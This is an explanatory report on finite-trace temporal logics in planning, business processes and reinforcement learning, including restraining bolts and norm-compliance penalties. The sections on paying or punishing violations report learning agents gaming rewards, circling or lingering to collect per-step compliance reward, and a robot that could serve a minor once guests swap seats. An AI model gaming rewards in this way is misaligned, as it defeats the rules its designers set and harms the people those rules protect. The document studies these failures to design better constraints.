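PPLTL and LTLf can express the same conditions, but the best known algorithms for translating between them take triply exponential time in either direction. In 2023, Bonassi and colleagues noted that no automated translator existed. People therefore have to write the past formula by hand, which is easy when the condition naturally concerns history. Sometimes they can swap each future operator for its past counterpart, so "eventually a and eventually b" becomes "once a and once b". In other cases, this gives the wrong formula.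 "Eventually (a, and eventually b)" requires b to hold at the same time as a or later, so the past version has to put b on the outside: "once (b, and once a)".

The team found no easy past version of one family of Torres and Baier's goals, in which "until" is nested inside "until", and left that family out of the classical comparison. The speed results apply to goals that people can state compactly in PPLTL, so an engineer who already has many LTLf formulas may not get the same benefit.

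### Recognising goals and checking business processes

Fuggitti and De Giacomo also worked with Ramon Fraga Pereira and Felipe Meneguzzi on inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The method in *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) takes a planning domain, an initial state, a set of candidate formulas and some observations, and returns a probability for each candidate. Someone watching the bar robot could use this to judge whether it is following the checking rule or just serving as fast as it can. The method in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) uses Mona to build a DFA for each candidate, then writes it into the domain for an ordinary planner. It accepts PPLTL goals but still has to build the automaton, a step that Plan4Past avoids.

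Finite traces suit business processes because an order or an insurance claim normally ends. Many analysts state the rules for a process in DECLARE, a set of templates published before 2013. Its "precedence" template, applied to check and serve, is the version of the bar rule that allows the robot never to serve. In PPLTL, this rule is "historically (if serve then once check)".

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) describes how to check a running process against ordinary rules and rules about the status of other rules, such as "if the robot breaks the checking rule, a manager must review the evening". Analysts may also want to know how far a finished record is from compliance. Fuggitti's doctoral thesis treats this as a search for the smallest repair, which a planner can carry out by keeping, adding or deleting events. If the record is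 greet, serve, check, it can be repaired with one change, either by deleting the serving or by adding a check before it.

The field has since turned to autonomous software agents. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025) defines its subject as using such agents to achieve the goals of business processes, and using ideas about agents to design and analyse those processes. De Giacomo is one of 18 authors of a research manifesto with the same title (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026). This places him among the people setting the field's agenda, but it is weak evidence that those people use LTLf.

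### Who writes the formulas

All these methods assume that the formula matches what its author meant. With Tathagata Chakraborti of IBM, Fuggitti built NL2LTL, a Python package that translates English instructions into temporal logic, so that office workers could describe a workflow without learning the notation. Users can replace its original language-understanding engine, Rasa, with a large language model such as GPT-4. Somebody still has to judge whether the resulting formula is right, and people are not very reliable at this.

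*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023), a study from outside the group, had already shown this for infinite traces. After a Facebook post by Vardi brought the two groups together, Di Stasio, Zhu and De Giacomo joined a follow-up on finite traces, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave simple questions about coloured lights to two classes of students who had attended lectures on LTLf and to people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The questions asked for both an LTL and an LTLf answer, and the rates below count both.

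| Group | People | Errors when writing formulas | Errors when explaining formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| Students, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Symposium, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |

The symposium group answered a random subset of the questions without an introduction to LTLf, and only ten of them finished in the 15 minutes they were initially given. Their higher rates therefore don't show that researchers understand the logic less well than students.

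Some of the mistakes would matter in a real system. When asked for a formula meaning that red is on exactly once, several people wrote "eventually (red, and next always not red)", which also allows red to come on earlier. Others had to explain "always (if red, then next (not red, and next red))". No finite trace in which red comes on can satisfy this formula, because each red requires another two steps later, but seven answers described an alternating pattern or a minimum length.

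The group has made such mistakes too. The 2022 planning paper listed an LTLf version of PDDL3's "hold-after" operator that no plan beyond a certain length could satisfy, and Bonassi and colleagues published a corrected version a year later. They also checked each pair of past and future formulas by building a DFA from each formula and confirming that the two matched. This check catches translation errors, but not cases where both formulas fail to express what the author intended. Greenman and colleagues didn't test past-time formulas, so their study doesn't show whether people find it easier to state rules that way.

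### Brescia, Toronto and the tools

Brescia is the clearest case of a planning group taking up PPLTL. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala had no part in the 2022 paper, and Bonassi was first author of both 2023 papers. But they wrote those papers with De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, and Brescia was already interested in conditions on whole plans, since Gerevini had led the 2009 paper on PDDL3. The university's repository lists two local authors, Gerevini and Scala, for a 2025 paper, *Planning for temporally extended goals in pure-past linear temporal logic*. It continues the joint work, covering Plan4Past for both classical and FOND planning.

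The work of Camacho and colleagues is better evidence of outside interest in LTLf planning, since none of the five belonged to De Giacomo's group. But their program also drew on Baier and McIlraith's 2006 methods, and McIlraith influenced De Giacomo's group too. Fuggitti attended her classes in Toronto and thanks her for her mentorship.

WhiteMech's *Plan4Past* (2021) is free software that anyone can run or modify. Bonassi and colleagues won a Best Student Paper Award for their 2023 classical-planning paper at ICAPS, the main international planning conference. The award shows that other planning researchers thought highly of the method, but it isn't evidence that anyone outside Rome, Oxford and Brescia has built a planner on it.

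## Rewards and restraining bolts for learning agents

A planner starts with a model of what each action does. A reinforcement learning agent starts without one, so it tries actions, observes the results and gradually comes to prefer the ones that earn more reward. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The rule "check before serving" doesn't fit this description, because the reward for serving depends on whether the agent checked earlier.

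### Rewards that depend on the past

In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied non-Markovian rewards, which depend on the history. They added enough information about the past to the state for the reward to depend on the state alone. Ronen Brafman, De Giacomo and Fabio Patrizi did this for rewards specified in LTLf and LDLf in 2018. The designer attaches a reward to each formula, and the agent earns that formula's reward at every step where the trace so far satisfies it.

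Their construction pairs each world state with a state of each formula's DFA. When the agent acts, the world changes, and each automaton reads the result and moves. The reward is the sum of the r's for the automata that are now in an accepting state. With 100 world states, the three-state automaton for the bar gives 300 pairs, and five such automata would give up to 24,300 combinations. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the original problem has a counterpart in the new one that earns the same reward, so standard learning algorithms work again. The agent only needs to know which state each automaton is in, so it never has to build the whole product.

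### The restraining bolt

In this construction, one designer describes the world for both the agent and the rule. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when two parties describe it independently, one for the agent and one for the rule. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners fit droids with a device that limits their behaviour.

One of the paper's examples is a robot waiter at a party. The robot senses its own position and the locations of drinks, snacks and people. The host wants it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. Following these rules depends on each guest's identity, age and items received, which the robot cannot sense but the bolt can. At each step, the bolt sends the robot the current state of each automaton and any reward due, but never this information about the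 guests. The bolt needs no model of the robot or the world. It only needs to know the rough size of the robot's ordinary rewards, so that it can scale its own.

The main theorem reduces this problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. The new MDP pairs the agent's state with the automaton states, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the agent with the bolt attached. Nobody has to write down how the two sets of features relate, because the world connects them. According to Favorito, one of the strongest assumptions is that the agent and the bolt sample the world at the same moments, which makes the "next" operator very hard to use in a bolt.

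The team tested the idea in simulation:

| Task | Bolt's rule | Agent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks | clear the columns from left to right | moves and fires | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks | the same | only moves | 1 hour |
| Sapientino | visit two cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | moves in any direction | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino | visit all three cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | drives forwards or backwards and turns | 1 hour |
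| Cocktail party | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | fetches and delivers | 3 minutes |

Sapientino is a children's game on a 5×7 grid with seven colours. The robots reached the full scores of 14 and 21 correct visits. At the party, with four deliveries to make to two guests, the robot settled on a policy that obeyed the rule after about a minute. The team chose each time limit so that training would always find a compliant policy. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn under a bolt, but not how often they fail to. The bolt also sped up learning by giving part of the reward early, whenever its automaton moved closer to acceptance. Favorito shows that this "reward shaping" does not change the optimal policies.

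### What obedience has to pay

The bolt rewards obedience but doesn't prevent disobedience. Suppose that serving at once gives the robot a reward of 10, that checking first delays serving by one step, and that the discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The bolt adds a reward of r at the end if the robot obeyed. Checking first is then worth 0.9(10 + r), which exceeds 10 only if r is greater than about 1.11.

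The threshold depends on how many customers are minors, whom the robot must turn away. If half are, checking first is worth 0.9(5 + r) on average, and r must exceed about 6.11. A reward of 5 would be enough if all the customers were adults, but it is too small when half are minors and the rule matters most. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right scale is important, but leave it outside the paper's scope.

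### What the agent cannot see

The proof of the main theorem also has a gap. Here q denotes the automaton states, s the agent's own state, ℓ the hidden fluents and a the action, with primes for the next step. De Giacomo and colleagues correctly observe that q′ can be computed from q and ℓ′ without knowing ℓ. They conclude that, given q, s and a, the probabilities of q′, s′ and ℓ′ don't depend on ℓ. This doesn't follow, because ℓ may influence ℓ′.

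Suppose that just after the robot starts work, somebody puts a bottle in one of two cupboards at random. A hidden fluent records which one, and the rule is "eventually find the bottle". The robot's state s is its position, which stays the same, and the automaton's state q is either *not found* or *found*. If the bottle is on the left, opening the left cupboard always succeeds, but given only q and s, it succeeds half the time, so the hidden fluent does affect the probabilities.

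The theorem itself fails here too. Suppose finding the bottle gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that remembers its first attempt can try one cupboard and then the other, which earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 on average. A policy based only on q and s has to be the same for both attempts. Always opening the left cupboard earns 0.5 on average, and the best such policy, choosing a cupboard at random each time, earns about 0.91.

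The theorem also assumes that, given q, s and the action, the hidden fluents have no further effect on the probabilities of the next q and s. Breakout seems to violate this, since the ball bounces off bricks that the agent can't see and the automaton doesn't track individually. The agents learned good policies anyway, so a violation doesn't always prevent learning in practice, but the guarantee of optimality no longer applies. The party robot is more worrying because it can learn from rewards which seat not to bring alcohol to. If the guests then swapped seats, it could serve a minor before the bolt's signals changed.

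Favorito's thesis repeats the proof. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an agent has to estimate hidden facts from its observations. Favorito distinguishes bolts from POMDPs, arguing that the bolt's features "remain visible" and the agent just doesn't use them. But only the bolt can see them, so the cupboard problem is partially observable for the robot. Favorito leaves LTLf rewards in POMDPs to future work.

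### Paying or blocking

De Giacomo and colleagues place the bolt within research on safety guarantees for learning systems, but they do not promise that the agent will comply during training, and they "do not guarantee the hard satisfaction of constraints even after training". The designer may ask for something the agent cannot do. Verifying the finished policy also requires a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's fluents, and the bolt was meant to make that modeling unnecessary.

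Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018, blocks any action that could break a safety rule, including during training, instead of adding rewards. In the bar, a shield would stop the robot from serving until somebody had checked the customer's age, however much reward the robot would get for serving. An owner who can't tolerate a single violation needs a shield. But a shield requires enough of a model to tell which actions are dangerous, and preventing the robot from serving too early doesn't make it check the customer's age. The bolt needs no such model and can reward the check itself.

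### Punishing violations instead

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) of TU Wien changed the bolt to penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance. They wanted agents to follow social, ethical and legal norms, many of which apply only under some condition. For example, "Always (if at a tree, then do not extract wood)" is true as long as the agent stays away from trees. A bolt that rewards every compliant step therefore also rewards an agent for wasting time, and in their experiments agents moved in circles to collect more reward.

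They give an example in which no value of the reward r works. A merchant earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market, and the rule forbids taking wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, r must exceed 103.1 for the merchant to prefer leaving the wood. But r must be below 60.0 for the merchant to prefer finishing the journey to lingering in a dangerous area and collecting r at each step.

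This is an objection to giving a reward at every step. The 2019 paper already allowed a fluent called Done, true only at the end of an episode, so that the bolt could give its reward once. With the merchant's numbers, a single final reward of 200 would make obedience the best of the three policies that Neufeld and colleagues compare. But the merchant would lose the whole reward after one violation, and would then have no reason to avoid a second.

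In the Viennese version, each formula describes a violation, and the agent loses r every time one occurs. The agent is therefore no longer rewarded for delaying, and it still has a reason to follow the rules after breaking one. This version also suits "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which apply once the agent has broken another rule. For example, the merchant should avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it should hand over its goods.

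Choosing the penalties still took trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms, and the method computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The paper proves that the resulting policy minimises violations in order of priority, using a discounted count in which violations that happen later weigh less.

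In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid danger. With only the norm to avoid danger, it circled near home until time ran out. With both norms and computed penalties of 15.5 and 57.5, it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and went around the next. Computing the two penalties for a small grid took about two and a half hours. The paper was one of three to win a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, according to VCLA's *IJCAI 2025 Distinguished Paper Award for TU Wien Researchers* (2025).

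An agent can also follow norms without trading rewards off against violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a separate system of Neufeld's that learns each action's expected reward and expected violations, and puts avoiding violations first. But Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that if every course of action carries some risk of breaking the top norm, an agent with a strict ranking may ignore its task and all the other norms to reduce that risk slightly. They use a looser ranking, and train neural networks to play Pac-Man under a normative bolt. Because the game has too many states for the 2025 algorithm, they search for suitable penalties by trying out samples.

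The restraining bolt is specific to De Giacomo's group. The Viennese team, which is outside the group, adopted the bolt's automaton construction, found a weakness and wrote three papers based on the repair, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation.

### Reward machines and learned rules

Reward machines are a similar idea with a separate origin. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and McIlraith, working in Toronto, introduced them in 2018, the same year as Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi's construction. A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives out rewards as an agent progresses through a task. De Giacomo and colleagues say the main difference is that their agent doesn't have to evaluate the formula itself. The Rome group also reused a Minecraft test from the 2018 Toronto paper, and Favorito credits a 2017 paper that McIlraith co-wrote with using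 reward shaping for this kind of reward.

Both approaches normally start from a rule written by a person. In 2020, De Giacomo, Favorito, Iocchi and Patrizi showed how to build one from examples. As Favorito describes it, an expert plays a simplified version of a game, producing traces labelled good or bad. An algorithm called L\* then builds a DFA that accepts the good traces and rejects the bad ones, and the DFA goes into a bolt for another agent, which may have different sensors and actions. L\* normally relies on a teacher who knows the right automaton and can answer queries about it. Since there was no such teacher, the team simulated one that approved every trace not labelled bad. The resulting bolt may therefore reward harmful behaviour that the examples did not include.

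### When the world itself has a memory

In 2019, Brafman and De Giacomo went further with regular decision processes, in which the history can affect what happens next as well as the reward, provided a finite automaton can track the dependence. For example, a door might open only for an agent that has asked for and received permission. Ronca has worked mainly on the hardest case, where the agent has to learn the automaton.

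Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, gave the first reinforcement learning algorithm for these processes with a polynomial guarantee. The agent acts at random, infers a probabilistic automaton from the resulting traces, turns the automaton into an MDP and solves it. It then repeats these steps with more data. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps needed is polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and seven other quantities.

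| Quantity | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| number of actions | the agent has many choices |
| 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount | distant rewards matter |
| largest reward | the stakes are high |
| number of automaton states | there is much to remember |
| 1/reachability | random actions seldom lead to some state |
| 1/distinguishability | two states produce almost the same traces |
| 1/degree of determinism | some possible outcome is rare |

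Ronca and De Giacomo proved that no algorithm can do without any of the seven, assuming that learning noisy parity functions, a problem used in cryptography, is hard. Their bound is polynomial but can still be enormous. If the agent doesn't know how many states the automaton has, the bound grows with 1/ε¹⁰ and 1/(1 − γ)³⁰, and at a discount of 0.9 the second factor alone is 10³⁰. Given an upper limit on the number of states, the exponents fall to 2 and 6. Real problems may need far fewer steps than these worst-case bounds. Even so, if only one sequence of 20 two-way choices opens a door, random exploration will find it about once in a million attempts.

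In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo used the unfinished automaton to guide exploration. A Markov abstraction assigns each history to one of finitely many states, and two histories can share a state only if every action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities after both. The method combines an automaton learner with an ordinary reinforcement learner. Its guarantee depends on how much data the automaton learner needs to settle each new state and how many episodes the ordinary learner needs to find a good policy or reach unexplored territory.

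The method also covers POMDPs with finitely many reachable belief states. The cupboard problem is one of these, because after one failed attempt the robot knows where the bottle is. An agent that learned such an abstraction could therefore solve it, unlike one that relied only on the bolt's automaton.

The experiments gave mixed results. On an 8×8 grid where the agent's position reading went blank a fifth of the time, the agent learned to behave optimally after about 500,000 episodes. The method did poorly where states were hard to distinguish, and it never converged on some problems. Ronca and colleagues compared their method with the Toronto group's method for learning reward machines, and each failed to converge on the other's test problems.

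An agent that explored at random in a real bar would serve people unchecked. Offline learning avoids this by using recorded behaviour. In 2023, Cipollone, Anders Jonsson, Ronca and Mohammad Sadegh Talebi published RegORL, an offline algorithm with a guarantee. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* that RegORL's bound depends on a measure of distinguishability that can shrink exponentially as the number of states grows. Their example is a T-shaped maze where a signal at the start shows which way to turn at the far end, and every cell in between looks the same. The measure shrinks here because it compares the probabilities of single traces, and any one long trace is very unlikely.

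Deb and colleagues compare whole patterns of traces instead, such as all those in which the agent turns left and earns a reward. Their bound depends on how complex the patterns must be to tell the states apart, and where simple patterns are enough, the algorithm needs exponentially less data. A 2025 paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, continued this approach. No such measure can make up for missing experience, so if the robot never checks in the recordings, the algorithm can't learn from them what happens after a check.

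The research has spread to Barcelona, where Jonsson and Ahana Deb work, and to Copenhagen, where Talebi works, but Ronca and Cipollone still connect it to De Giacomo's group. Two papers from autumn 2026, *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, cite Brafman and De Giacomo's definition. The first also cites the offline work, and its title refers to distinguishability, the quantity that has limited these algorithms since 2021.
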